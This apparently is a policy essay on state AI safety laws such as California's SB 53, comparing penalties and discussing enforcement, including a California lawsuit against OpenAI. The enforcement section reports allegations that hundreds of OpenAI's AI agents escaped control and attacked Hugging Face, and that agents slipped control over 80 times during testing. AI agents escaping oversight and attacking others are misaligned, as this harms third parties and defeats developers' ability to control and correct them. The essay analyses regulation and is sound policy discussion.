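In the invented example, the developer saved $6 million on average by doing a shallow assessment. If its framework had promised a full assessment, the shallow one would have broken the law. A $1 million fine would still leave the shallow assessment $5 million cheaper, even if the state caught the developer every time. For a developer with revenue of $20 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, and a 1% chance of paying it would offset the $6 million saving.

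Comparing maximum fines makes the EU's law look somewhat stronger than it is, since regulators seldom impose the maximum. California might also count each false statement or missed report as a separate violation. A developer found to have lied about safety could also lose customers and staff, and private lawsuits against it would be stronger. Those consequences may deter developers more than the fine does, but they depend on someone first proving the violation.

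New York similarly reduced its penalties. Its legislature had voted for fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the rewritten law lowered these limits to $1 million and $3 million.

### Enforcement so far

The most prominent case so far is a lawsuit that relies on much older law. California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. In September he said he was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026). He served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of that month (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and announced the suit on 16 November (California Department of Justice, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

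The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents. OpenAI had assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. The state alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The state also accuses OpenAI of breaking its internal policies, and says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

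If the allegations are accurate, OpenAI's oversight was cosmetic in the sense used here, because the company had a monitoring process but the warning signs didn't change what it did. No court has yet tested the allegations. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company takes misalignment seriously and will keep working with the Attorney General on industry-wide safety standards (Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*).

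Pusateri has a point about incentives, since other developers may have had similar escapes and kept quiet, and they will have noticed what happened to OpenAI after it disclosed its own. But Hugging Face had announced the breach before OpenAI explained it, so OpenAI's disclosure was not entirely voluntary. A rule that waived fines for incidents reported promptly, but not for concealed ones, would separate the two better than a lawsuit can.

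The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Misleading the public and breaking one's own policies are close to what SB 53 forbids, but the law's penalties are small. The suit also seeks a court order to stop OpenAI's risky testing, which would change more than a $1 million fine could. Florida's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, had sued OpenAI in June, alleging that it released ChatGPT without knowing whether it was safe (Barmann).

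### Can disclosure come first and verification later?

The strongest defence of SB 53 is the Carnegie report of November 2026. Ziosi and the other contributors describe an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by making developers produce evidence about risks, which legislators can use to write better rules later. On this view, a modest law is a first step, and it would be unfair to judge it as a finished one.

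The report acknowledges gaps and calls on California to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and to prepare for AI systems that automate AI research. It also argues that early choices, such as how detailed a framework has to be, will shape how the state manages risk for years. That is a reason not to rely on fixing the law later. If OES accepts vague frameworks in 2026, developers and their lawyers will treat vagueness as the standard, and a court may eventually agree, as courts did with grievance procedures.

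Critics think the law conceded too much from the start. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that legislators weakened it after the technology industry lobbied them. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 partly because it might give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest models. The law he signed instead could give the same false sense of security to a reader who sees a published framework, a release report and a state office that receives summaries.

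Both sides can accept that disclosure is useful. A published framework gives an auditor, a journalist or an Attorney General something to compare with a developer's conduct, and without one it is hard to show that a company broke its commitments. They disagree about whether verification will follow. In the Hugging Face case, the victim did the checking. California has since begun to set standards for auditors, which supports the Carnegie report's optimism, but frontier developers there still have no duty to give auditors access.

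A federal law could bring the rules closer to meeting these conditions or move them further away. Congress is considering a comprehensive AI bill that OpenAI and Anthropic support (Barmann), and the US government has said it wants a national framework that can override state laws (CSIS). If Congress copied only the measures the states share, it would keep the published frameworks but could drop the Illinois audit.
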